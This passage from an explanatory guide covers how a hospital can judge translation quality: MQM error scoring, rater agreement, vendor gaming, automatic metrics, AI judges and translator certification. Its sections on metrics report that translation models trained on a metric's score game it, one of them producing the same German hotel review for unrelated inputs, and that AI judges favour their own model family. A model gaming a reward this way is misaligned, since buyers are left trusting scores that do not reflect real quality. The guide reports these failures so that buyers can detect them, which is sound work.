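A list of error types written for repair instructions works badly for advertisements, and most buyers order more than one kind of text. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of a European Union project in 2014, therefore provides a large catalogue of them, and each buyer chooses which to use and how much each counts. W3C's *MQM Terminology* groups the types under accuracy, terminology, fluency, style, design, local conventions such as date formats, and suitability for the intended readers. A hospital might leave out design and count each accuracy error twice.

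An international standard, ISO 5060, followed in February 2024, according to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*. The standard, ISO's *Translation services* (2024), uses the same general method of error types, penalty points and a final rating, for both human and machine translations. It gives guidance but leaves the details open. Balbo, in *ISO 5060:2024*, written for a trade association of translation companies, considers this flexibility valuable. But two vendors can both follow ISO 5060 and give the same page different scores, so the hospital still has to ask each vendor for its error types, weights and pass mark.

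### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer assesses 1,000 words of the handbook with MQM. She reads the English and the Chinese together, and when she finds an error she highlights the words involved. In "keep taking the kidney medicine", she would highlight the Chinese for "keep taking". She then picks the error's type from the list, here mistranslation, which comes under accuracy.

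Next she chooses a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the current version of MQM for the council that maintains it. They describe four levels, with these usual weights:

- neutral (0), for matters of preference and for faults that were not the translator's
- minor (1), for errors with a limited effect on how well readers can use or understand the text
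- major (5), for errors that seriously affect its use, for example through a significant change of meaning
- critical (25), for errors that make the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm

Each error costs its severity weight, multiplied by a weight for its type if the buyer has set one. The reviewer adds up these penalty points and divides by the number of words, usually counted in the source text:

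raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words)

Eight minor errors and one major error add up to 13 penalty points, so the handbook scores 98.7. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, the buyer accepts at most 10 points per 1,000 words. That sets the pass mark at 99, so the handbook fails.

Raw scores bunch together just below 100, and the pass mark differs from one kind of text to another. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might want 99.5, while one who needs technical help pages might accept 97.2. To make the results easier to read, the council also publishes a calibrated formula. The buyer decides how many points per 1,000 words are acceptable (*T*) and picks a convenient pass mark (*P*). If *N* is the number of points per 1,000 words that the reviewer found, then

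calibrated score = 100 − *N* × (100 − *P*) ÷ *T*

If 20 error points are allowed and the pass mark is 85, a translation with 15.6 points scores 88.3 and passes. Its raw score of 98.44 would also pass, against a raw pass mark of 98. Calibration stretches the scale so that people can use one pass mark for every kind of text, without changing which translations pass.

### A wrong dose that costs as much as 25 commas

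Two translations of the same 1,000 words can get the same score even if their errors differ greatly in seriousness. One might have 25 minor errors, such as misplaced commas and slightly awkward phrases. The other might have a single error that tells patients to take four tablets once a day when the English said one tablet four times a day. Each minor error adds 1 penalty point and the dosage error adds 25, so both translations score 97.5. A doctor who sees only the score cannot tell which translation has the dangerous error.

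Dividing by the number of words makes this worse in longer texts. The table shows what happens to a translation whose only fault is the wrong dose, at the three raw pass marks above.

| Words assessed | Raw score | Pass mark 97.2 | Pass mark 99 | Pass mark 99.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1,000 | 97.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2,500 | 99.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5,000 | 99.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

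The patient takes the same four tablets in every row. A vendor could improve the score by having the reviewer read another 4,000 words of harmless text.

A heavier weight would help, but the weight of 25 is only a convention. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a competition for software that predicts translation quality, uses an MQM formula that weights critical errors at 10. Under that formula, the score of a 1,000-word translation whose only error is the wrong dose would rise to 99.0. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues dropped the critical level because they thought raters would find it hard to distinguish critical errors from major ones. They chose a weight of 5 for major errors, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, after testing which weights ranked translation systems most consistently. That is a reasonable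 way to choose weights for ranking systems, but it doesn't account for the harm a wrong dose could do to a patient.

The usual fix is to fail any translation that contains a critical error, whatever its score. Lommel and colleagues report that many assessment schemes already do this. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had three AI models translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, and specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations. By score alone, 48 passed, but nine of those contained a critical error and failed under the stricter rule.

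All nine had scored between 87, the pass mark, and 95, the minimum for the top grade. They could not have scored higher, because one critical error takes off more than five points in any text shorter than 500 words, and these were single paragraphs. A long document with the same mistakes could have received the top grade. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the stricter rule for readers who cannot check a translation against its source, but think the plain score may be better for experts who can spot and correct an isolated error.

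Automatic failure makes the result for a translation of thousands of words depend on one reviewer's choice between "major" and "critical". If a failure also cuts the vendor's fee, the vendor will contest that choice. A hospital can lower the stakes by holding the text until someone corrects the critical error, and by deciding separately how much to pay the vendor.

### Long documents, short ones and single sentences

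The formula assumes that readers tolerate errors in proportion to length, so that seven pages may contain seven times as many as one page. But Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a single page for one major mistranslation and seven pages for only three or four. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have noticed a few errors become more alert to the next ones.

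Quality managers who were asked how many errors they would accept in samples of different sizes gave answers that followed a logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The council's non-linear formula uses such a curve instead of a fixed allowance per 1,000 words. With a curve drawn through the large buyer's figures, for example, a 30-page document would fail at between five and six major errors, compared with 30 under the linear formula.

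The evidence for the curve is informal. Lommel and colleagues advise putting the question to managers who do not know the linear formula well, or telling them not to calculate in proportion, and both make a curved answer more likely. It is still plausible that readers lose patience with a long document full of mistakes, but the curve describes that patience and not the harm an error can do. A wrong dose is equally dangerous on page 1 and page 30, so critical errors still need to trigger automatic failure, even though the non-linear formula counts them more heavily in a long text than the linear one does.

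Lommel and colleagues divide assessments into three ranges by sample length. The linear formula works from roughly 300 to 5,000 words, provided that the sample is close to the length for which the buyer set the pass mark. Above 5,000 words, they recommend the non-linear formula. Below about 250 words, or one page, they think no error score is reliable unless the sample is the whole text. For smaller samples, they recommend the statistical methods that factories use to inspect batches of goods. These methods give the chance that the buyer will accept a bad batch and the chance that the buyer will reject a good one, but they do not rate quality.

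They therefore consider a score for a single sentence meaningless, whether a person or a machine produces it. One reason is statistical, since a reader can infer little about the rest of a document from one sentence. The other is that a sentence can have several interpretations, and about any one of them "two linguists are bound to have three opinions". Even the American Translators Association's certification exam, which uses one-page passages, has two people mark each passage.

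The argument holds for estimating how good a translator or a long document is, but a doctor on a ward usually wants to know whether any sentence in a discharge sheet could hurt the patient. A reviewer can read the whole sheet and tell her that "stop" has become "keep taking" without scoring the sentence. A score for the sheet would be misleading, because two misplaced commas in 100 words give a raw score of 98, which is below a pass mark of 99.

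### Whether two reviewers give the same score

A score is useful to a buyer only if another competent reviewer would have given roughly the same one. Freitag and colleagues ran the study that made MQM the standard method in machine translation research. Professional translators used it to mark errors in human and machine translations of news from English into German and from Chinese into English. Other professionals and crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) rated the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors.

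The crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. Professionals ranked it second, behind the other human translation, whether they used the same simple scale or MQM. Crowd workers seemed to prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. A buyer risks the same problem by having a bilingual employee with no training in translation do the scoring.

Marking errors also made the professionals agree more with each other. For German, agreement between pairs of raters was 0.58 with MQM and 0.30 with the simple scale. For Chinese, it was 0.41 and 0.17. But marking errors cost three times as much, and the raters still differed in strictness. For Chinese, the strictest rater's average penalty was 1.8 times the most lenient rater's. At that ratio, if the limit were 10 points, a text that got 7 points from the most lenient rater would pass, but the strictest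 rater would give it between 12 and 13 points and fail it.

Those systems are now out of date, and as translations improve, reviewers have to agree about smaller faults. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested agreement in 70 language pairs at Apple. Two annotators independently applied MQM to each passage, and most passages were around 140 words long. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

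Nearly all the language pairs fell below that level. Almaghout and colleagues name Russian and Chinese into English as exceptions, but a discharge sheet is translated out of English. For English into Hindi and Thai, agreement was close to zero or negative. The annotators hardly agreed even on which passages were free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues concede that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for such a subjective task. They also could not always get professional graders for rare language pairs, so the worst results may be due more to the choice of graders than to MQM.

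In *LQM* (2026), which proposes a more linguistically detailed version of MQM, annotators mostly marked the same regions of the text as wrong. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.68 on the broad type of error but only 0.43 on severity. Disagreements about severity usually affect the score more, because marking a minor error as major multiplies its penalty by five, while marking a spelling error as a grammar error usually changes nothing.

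Annotators seem to have particular trouble rating the severity of errors in Chinese. Silva and colleagues, most of whom worked for the translation company Unbabel, had an expert check how experienced annotators had marked errors in machine-translated customer-service emails. The expert disagreed with the severity rating of 44% of the errors marked in Traditional Chinese and 20% of those in Simplified Chinese. Severity ratings were better in Korean, but 59% of the marked errors had the wrong type or were not errors at all. Silva and colleagues attributed this partly to the error list, which was designed for European languages and had no category for Korean particles, so annotators marked particle errors as preposition errors.

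Lommel and colleagues expect low agreement on short passages, which they attribute to the nature of language rather than to faults in the reviewers, and argue that trained reviewers converge on larger samples. Random differences do cancel out over many sentences, but a strict reviewer stays strict however much she reads. Freitag and colleagues' raters each marked about 10,000 Chinese segments, far more than any hospital would pay for, and a gap remained between the strictest and the most lenient, though some of it may be because they marked different documents. A buyer who wants to follow a vendor's scores over time should keep the same reviewer, or have old and new reviewers mark some of the same pages.

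*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that reviewers given the easier task of choosing the better of two translations agreed with each other more than reviewers who scored each one with MQM. A hospital choosing between two agencies could have both translate the same pages and ask reviewers which version is better. It would learn which agency did better, but both versions might still contain a wrong dose.

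### A second look at the error list

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a professional reviews an existing list of translation errors. Their raters worked on news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. They could delete, change or add entries, and nobody told them who had made the list.

When raters reviewed a colleague's list, they deleted 25% of the errors in the Chinese translations and 21% in the German. They also marked new errors, equal to 59% and 55% of the original number. On average, a list of 100 errors therefore grew to about 134 in both languages. If the second rater was right, the first had found between 55% and 60% of the errors. Raters who reviewed their own lists deleted only about a tenth of the errors but still added at least 30%, so much of the difference between the first and second lists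 comes from errors that people overlook on a first reading.

A score based on one reading is therefore probably too high. If the missed errors are as serious as the others, a handbook that loses 8 points on the first reading loses nearly 11 after the second, enough to fail if the limit is 10. Riley and colleagues also found that lists of errors agreed better with other raters' lists after someone had reviewed them, which suggests that the changes were mostly improvements.

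Second raters do not check everything they receive. Riley and colleagues added false major errors to the ratings, each marking one or two words that none of the original raters had faulted. The second raters left 13% of these false errors unchanged in the Chinese translations and 25% in the German, and one rater kept 79%. A scorecard can therefore have a second rater's approval even if that rater accepted the marked errors without checking them.

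### Raising the score without improving the translation

Vendors can appeal a score. *Translation services* (2022), the ISO's draft of ISO 5060, has a section on resolving disputes, and the European Commission's contractors can object to their marks. The obvious thing to dispute is the severity of an error. A translation with 14 points fails if the limit is 10, but if the vendor persuades the reviewer that one major error was minor, the total drops to 10 and the translation passes.

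Many such objections are fair. Riley and colleagues' second raters, who had no money at stake, rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the errors the first raters had marked. But they also looked for errors the first raters had missed, which a vendor has no reason to do. Suppose a translated handbook has 12 error points. An appeal that only removes errors, at the rate Riley and colleagues found, would lower the score to about 9, which is a pass. A complete second reading would raise it to about 16. A buyer who allows appeals should therefore have the second reviewer reread the whole sample, and tell vendors so in advance.

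Under the car industry's scheme, an evaluator who cannot decide whether an error is serious or minor must choose serious, according to *Introduction to SAE J2450* by the translation company Milestone Localization. This rule leaves less to argue about and suits medical texts, but it will fail some adequate translations. The research on agreement shows how much vendors could dispute, but it cannot show how often they would win because it did not involve real vendors.

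A vendor can also raise its score by putting effort only into what the list covers. Under J2450, better style doesn't raise the score, and SAE International recognises this problem by advising against using the scheme for marketing texts. W3C notes that leaving out error types also improves the score artificially unless the formula corrects for it. If the hospital's scheme leaves out terminology, a vendor can get every drug name slightly wrong and still score 100.

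The counting rules also affect the score. MQM allows a reviewer to count a repeated error at a reduced rate. That is fair to a translator who chose one unsuitable word for "clinic" and used it 30 times, but much less sensible if the repeated error is a wrong dose in the instructions for three different patients. Freitag and colleagues told raters to record no more than five errors per segment, so most segments with nine errors would be penalised no more than if they had five. Lommel and colleagues mention that ISO 5060 also lets evaluators divide by the number of words in the target text. A wordier translation then gets a slightly better score for the same errors. These rules have practical purposes, and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to favour vendors, but a vendor who knows them can see where an error lowers the score least.

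Pass marks can also drift towards the quality vendors already deliver. Lommel and colleagues include one organisation's account of setting up its MQM scheme. Its evaluators had previously marked errors but judged acceptability separately, rejecting some translations with two or three errors and accepting others with 20. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which they had rejected translations, then tried different weights until the scores came close to that threshold. It also kept asking evaluators whether the result matched their impression. This keeps the scores in line with experienced judgment, but if the evaluators had been too lenient, the new pass mark would also be too lenient.

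An evaluator who already thinks a translation is good enough can also choose severities that let it pass, much as some of the European Commission's evaluators gave generous overall marks. A buyer who doesn't know the language can look for this in the scores. If dozens of translations have just under 10 points and hardly any have 11 or 12, someone is probably adjusting the severities.

The opposite happens if a buyer pays reviewers for each error or drops those who find few. Reviewers then have a reason to report matters of taste, or to split one bad phrase into three errors. Freitag and colleagues asked raters to record two mistranslated words as two separate errors, which is good practice in research but leaves a paid reviewer some freedom in how to count. A second reviewer would remove much of this padding but not all, judging by how many false errors Riley and colleagues' raters left in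 place. Translators have long complained that some clients use quality reviews as an excuse to penalise them or renegotiate the price. But translators have an interest in the matter, and their complaints do not show how common the practice is.

### What the doctor can learn from the scorecard

The doctor cannot tell whether the reviewer's entries are right, and the scorecard omits any errors the reviewer missed. But she can check the arithmetic and ask how many words the reviewer read, which weights the score uses and how many of the listed errors are critical. She should look at the critical errors before the score.

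She should also ignore small changes in the score. A fall from 99.1 to 98.6 between two samples of 1,000 words can come from a single major error, or from two reviewers disagreeing about whether an error is major or minor. A steady fall over a year, with the same reviewer and the same rules, is a good reason to question the vendor. The types of error can help her decide what to ask. Wrong drug names throughout one chapter suggest a translator who does not know the subject, while missing sentences and spelling mistakes suggest haste.

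The doctor can improve the assessment by setting the severity of each accuracy error herself, if the reviewer explains the errors in English. A linguist can see that the Chinese gives a different number of tablets but may not know whether the difference matters. Taking four tablets at once might cause a stomach ache with one drug and kill the patient with another. The doctor still has to trust the reviewer's explanation, but a vendor who disputes the severity has to argue with someone who knows the drug.

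## Automatic quality scores and AI judges

A hospital that discharges patients every day can hardly pay a skilled reviewer to mark every error in each discharge sheet translated into Chinese. Software can score a sheet in seconds. Some programs predict the rating a human would give, and general AI models such as Claude or ChatGPT will list the errors in a translation if asked. A doctor can read either result without knowing Chinese.

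Automatic quality scores are now good at showing which of two translation systems is better on average. They are much less reliable for a single passage. A vendor who knows which scoring software the buyer uses can also pick translations that score well on it.

### Predicting a human rating

Researchers call any program that scores translations a metric. The older metrics need a reference, which is a correct human translation of the same text. One of them, chrF, counts the short sequences of letters that the translation and the reference share. A hospital buying a translation doesn't have a reference, so it needs quality estimation, which uses only the source text and the translation.

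COMETKiwi is a typical quality-estimation model from 2022. Its developers started with a language model that had learned from text in many languages and converts the English and the Chinese into lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, whatever their language. The developers then trained it on translations that people had rated. Training of this kind typically reduces the average of

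(predicted rating − human rating)²

After that, the model can predict a rating for a translation that nobody has rated. Many of the human ratings come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which every year compares translation systems and the programs that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Google model, MetricX-25, that learned from the ratings from 2015 to 2023. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), it scored single passages better than its predecessor did, but it wasn't consistently better at ranking whole systems.

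Other models mark the errors. Google's GemSpanEval was trained on past MQM annotations to identify the wrong words in a translation and rate how serious each error is. If a wrong word occurs more than once in the passage, the model includes enough neighbouring words to show which occurrence is the error.

A model trained this way learns which translations people tend to rate badly. A Chinese sentence that says "keep taking the kidney medicine" may still get a good rating because it closely resembles a good translation. The model may also miss wrong doses. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that COMET, a related metric that also uses a reference, is insensitive to numbers and names.

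### Asking an AI model for a list of errors

A general AI model can act as a judge without special training. In a widely copied method called GEMBA-MQM, the prompt contains the source, the translation, the MQM error types and severities, and three worked examples. The model lists errors in the same format, and a program adds up the penalty points as it would for a human reviewer's list.

Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, tested how well GPT-4o classified errors with this prompt in translations from Chinese into English. In one test, half of the 1,000 passages were perfect, but GPT-4o labelled none of them error-free. In another, with equal numbers of major and minor errors, it labelled 64% as major and 19% as minor. Kim marked the words to be judged in advance, which may have encouraged the model to find fault. The prompt also did not offer "no error" as a severity level. Asking for a score out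 of 100 against a written scale helped, but GPT-4o still failed to recognise most of the perfect passages.

That model is now old, but a ward can run the same test on a current one. The test should include some translations that a bilingual person has already found correct, to show whether the judge flags everything.

Patient privacy is another concern, since most of these judges run on another company's computers. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that freely available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers, are highly competitive at ranking translation systems. These models produce a score, a list of errors and suggested corrections from one prompt.

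### What a score means to the buyer

Quality scores from different tools are not directly comparable. COMETKiwi's scores usually lie between 0 and 1, while MetricX predicts penalty points from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Even two AI judges that use the same prompt and the same scale of 0 to 100 spread their scores differently. Lavie and colleagues calculated how large the gap between two translation systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. It was 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 1.9 with DeepSeek-V3. A buyer who sees an agency advertise a three-point lead over its rival needs to know which judge produced it, because three points is above the DeepSeek-V3 threshold but below the GPT-4.1 one.

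AI judges give steadier scores than people. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares ten annotators with the company's own AI judge, TransRubric, on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had a typical standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with about 3 for ten runs of TransRubric. But a judge that misunderstands a word such as "hold" will probably misunderstand it in every run. When choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with the experts' revised scores 60% of the time, while the annotators averaged 55%. Neither figure is high, but TransRubric was about as good as one of the better annotators.

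A judge can agree almost perfectly with humans about which system is better and still miss many critical errors. Suppose one agency gets 20 sentences in 1,000 dangerously wrong and another gets 80, and the judge catches half of each. It finds 10 at the first agency and 40 at the second, so it ranks them correctly, as it would in nearly every test of that size. But it also misses 50 dangerous sentences. Averaging over 1,000 sentences is enough to choose an agency, but not to establish that the one sheet a patient takes home is safe.

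### The WMT results for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. Human evaluators marked errors, and for 14 pairs they also rated each passage from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). The organisers checked how well 48 metrics, including 12 general AI models, matched the human ratings. The 2026 figures below come from *Hy-MT3*, which reprints official results for eight priority language directions.

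| Metric | Needs a reference | 2025, systems | 2025, passages | 2026, systems | 2026, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Target text only | No | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |
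| Source text only | No | 0.509 | 0.193 | – | – |

The figures for systems measure how well a metric matches human raters on which of two systems is better and how certain that ranking is. Random scores would get about 0.5. The 2025 figures for passages are the share of comparisons in which the metric matched the human rater on which of two translations was better, or on whether they were equal. The 2026 figures for passages are correlations, so they can't be compared with those for 2025.

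The organisers deliberately withheld information from the metrics in the last two rows. The source-only metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its 0.193 is the share of ties. Tossing a coin and never calling a tie would therefore be right about 40% of the time. The best metric of 2025 was right 56% of the time on passages, and it needed a reference translation. The metric given only the target text could not check whether the meaning was right, yet it did slightly better than both COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1, so good scores in 2025 evidently depended a lot on how the translation read.

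AI judges did better against older metrics in 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash outperformed them on single passages as well as systems, without using a reference translation. A correlation of 0.736 with human ratings still leaves nearly half of the variation in those ratings unexplained (1 − 0.736² = 0.46). Some of that unexplained variation is disagreement between humans, which no judge could predict.

A ward would find a plain yes or no more useful than a ranking. WMT26 (2026) added a task in which software decides whether a passage is free of errors and can be released without human review.

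### Errors and languages that the scores miss

Some systems in the 2025 competition produced the wrong language, dialect or script. They often wrote standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and some wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had used automatic scores to decide which systems human evaluators should see, but the scores did not reflect these errors. The organisers announced that human evaluators would assess every system in the 2026 competition, WMT26.

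Lavie and colleagues then tested whether each metric could pick out catastrophic translations, meaning those a human had rated below 10 out of 100. They measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. They used the best cut-off for each metric, an advantage a buyer would not have.

| Translating English into | Second human | Claude 4 | COMETKiwi-22 | Source text only |
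|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 55% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 58% | 18% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% | 13% |

So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that a metric would score 76% if it labelled every one catastrophic, and Claude 4 scored only slightly higher. Claude 4 did much better in Serbian, though still worse than the second human. In Russian, even the second human rarely agreed with the first about which translations were catastrophic. A hospital's translations are closer to the Russian case, because most are usable and dangerous ones are rare.

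Software is even worse at locating errors. On average, the best program at WMT25 scored 13% for marking the same characters as a human, while a second human scored 47%. For English into Chinese, the second human scored only 12% and the best program 9%. In Ki and colleagues' study, English speakers gained little from highlighted errors in a language they could not read. These programs would also put many of the highlights in the wrong place.

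WMT25 included separate test sets for particular weaknesses. Several quality-estimation models gave high scores to translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent text unrelated to the source. In a discharge sheet, that could be an invented instruction at the end. For 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages, correlations with human ratings were mostly below 0.4, and for Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, they fell to about 0.1. Lavie and colleagues also warn that trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into less common languages, so a buyer should not use the same pass mark for Spanish and a rare language.

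### Choosing the translation that scores best

A vendor with a translation model can generate 20 Chinese versions of a sentence, score them all and deliver the one with the highest score. The versions differ in quality, but the metric's error also differs from one version to the next. Picking the highest score therefore favours both better translations and translations that the metric overrates.

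Suppose that real quality and the metric's errors are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-scoring of 20 versions will score about 13 points above average, but its real quality will be only about 6.6 points above average. The buyer does get a better translation, but the improvement is half as large as the score suggests.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference and measured it in translations from English into Chinese. They had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each sentence and used COMET to choose the one closest to the others. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 for the model's ordinary output to 88.4 for the chosen translations. According to earlier research, a gain of that size normally means that people prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time.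 But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and BLEU, another metric that counts words shared with a reference, fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

chrF and BLEU also penalise good translations that use different words from the reference, so those falls do not prove that the translations became worse. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen in this way, but human judgment is needed to tell how much of the gain is real. At WMT 2024, the Tower system, which chose its output with COMET, came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs but not in the human evaluation.

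Developers can also use a metric earlier, to select the translations used to train a model. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected with different metrics from a pool of 10 million. Each model tended to score best on the metric used to select its examples, or on a similar one. Most metrics scored all of these models above one trained on random examples, but the top-scoring model varied by metric.

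Lavie and colleagues found signs of the same effect in 2025. When they left out translation systems that developers might have tuned to metrics, COMET's agreement with humans on ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. Developers had probably not yet tuned many systems to AI judges, so this does not show that AI judges are harder to game. When Pombal and colleagues used an AI judge called Prometheus to choose translations from Chinese into English, Prometheus's average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores both fell.

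Developers have since begun to use AI judges to develop translation models. Tencent created TransRubric partly to guide the development of its models, and also uses it as the main measure of their quality. On translations between Chinese and 32 other languages, Tencent's new model beat the previous one by 3.6 points on TransRubric but by only 0.3 on GEMBA with an OpenAI model as judge. TransRubric may just be more sensitive to real improvements, but a buyer should put more trust in a measure that the vendor did not use during development.

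### A hotel review that passes as any translation

Training a translation model to raise a metric's score can do more damage than using the metric to choose among finished translations. Yan and colleagues trained translation models in the usual way, then trained them further with a metric's score as the reward. One of the metrics was BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference translation.

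When they did this for English into German, the model began to translate very different English sentences as the same German hotel review. The review praised the hotel's location and staff, and contained the invented word *hilfehilfsbereit*, roughly "help-helpful". Its two most common versions made up more than a third of the model's test translations (1,075 of 3,003). BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

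Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations. They attribute the German one to the many hotel reviews in the training data, which made it easy for the model to produce. Training on a different metric, BARTScore, led a German-to-English model to write "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on COMET did not cause this kind of collapse, but BLEU fell by 15%.

Even a buyer who knew no German would realize something was wrong with a page of German hotel reviews. BLEURT doesn't use the source text, so the experiment doesn't show that a quality-estimation model, which does, can be exploited as completely. A ward should worry more about a milder failure, in which training for the score produces smooth, reassuring Chinese that leaves out whatever the metric doesn't detect.

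### Judges related to the translator

Asking a chatbot to check its own translation can catch slips, but it is a poor way to find out whether the chatbot misinterpreted the source. If a model translates "hold the kidney medicine" into Chinese as "keep taking the kidney medicine", the same model acting as judge will probably interpret the English the same way and miss the error.

Metrics with different names may also be related. At WMT25, 12 of the 48 metrics used the same underlying language model, XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics built on the same language model tended to rise and fall together during training. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies, including one on translation, in which AI judges favoured text from their own model family.

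The results in *Hy-MT3* also hint at this. TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model, in reasoning mode, ranked first as a translator under TransRubric, with 94.1 points to the runner-up's 92.1. Under GEMBA, with an OpenAI model as judge, it ranked fourth. This is weak evidence, because the two scoring methods differ in other ways and the DeepSeek model ranked fifth under TransRubric with reasoning switched off.

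As with machine back-translation, checking a translation with a different company's model should help but will not remove every shared mistake. For example, both models may have seen few discharge instructions in Somali.

### What another metric, a panel or a human recovers

Researchers usually respond to metric interference by choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, the second metric should show only the real improvement, which was 6.6 points in the example with 20 versions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will show about 9.9 points, so half of the inflation remains.

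Pombal and colleagues tested several remedies on Tower. This table shows how closely each matched human raters when comparing Tower with other systems.

| Method of scoring | All rival systems | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which Tower used | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| Average of several other metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET with a statistical correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

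Neither switching to another metric nor taking a simple average of several recovered anything in this case. To make the correction, Pombal and colleagues used translations that no metric had influenced to learn how COMET's scores relate to those of other metrics. They then predicted the score COMET would have given Tower without the interference. The gain was tiny, though a version that learned from more systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866. A hospital has no reference translations, so it would have to rely on quality-estimation metrics. With only those, the correction reached 0.820, slightly worse than COMET alone.

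Combining metrics helped more against universal translations. When Yan and colleagues rewarded their model for both BLEURT and COMET, or for BLEURT and a metric that matches individual words, the hotel review disappeared and the translations became as varied as human ones. A sentence that scores well because of a flaw in one metric is unlikely to also score well because of a different flaw in another. But Yan and colleagues point out that their method cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

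Panels of judges do not reliably beat a good single judge on ordinary translations. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, which describes a joint entry by Charles University in Prague and the company Phrase, reports that a well-chosen combination of metrics can help. In Lavie and colleagues' results, one joint entry scored 0.487 on passages, just above the two teams' own main entries (0.478 and 0.467). It scored 0.609 at ranking systems, far below the university's own 0.760.

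WMT still trusts human evaluation most. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic results might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their output, and said the human ranking would replace them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, using one quality-estimation model to select translations and five other metrics to evaluate them, along with human raters for English into Japanese.

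A hospital can do the same by having an independent reviewer read a random sample of the sheets that the software has scored. The sample must include sheets with high scores, because a reviewer who sees only flagged sheets can find false alarms but not the errors the software missed. A vendor who has tuned its translations to the software will also have few sheets flagged. The hospital should not tell the vendor which software it uses. This prevents the vendor from tuning to that exact model, though the metric the vendor does tune to may well be similar.

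## Credentials, test pieces, references and reputation

A hospital can check the vendor instead of the translation. It can ask whether the translator is certified, whether the agency follows a recognised standard, how well it did on a test piece and what other clients think of it. These checks cost little, require no Chinese and happen before any patient receives a discharge sheet.

All of them also concern work the vendor did earlier or for someone else, so the doctor has to assume that the same people will take the same care over her job.

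### Certification exams

The American Translators Association (ATA) certifies translators by exam. Candidates translate two of three passages, each around 225 to 275 words, according to Kent State University's *How to Become a Certified Translator*. The ATA's *Four Myths About ATA's Certification Exam* gives the time limit as three hours. Two graders mark errors using the same written rules, and a third decides if they cannot agree.

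The graders therefore see about 500 words, or some 30 sentences, by someone who knew that experts would look for every mistake. This is good evidence of the translator's skill, but much weaker evidence of how carefully they do routine work for a client who cannot read the result.

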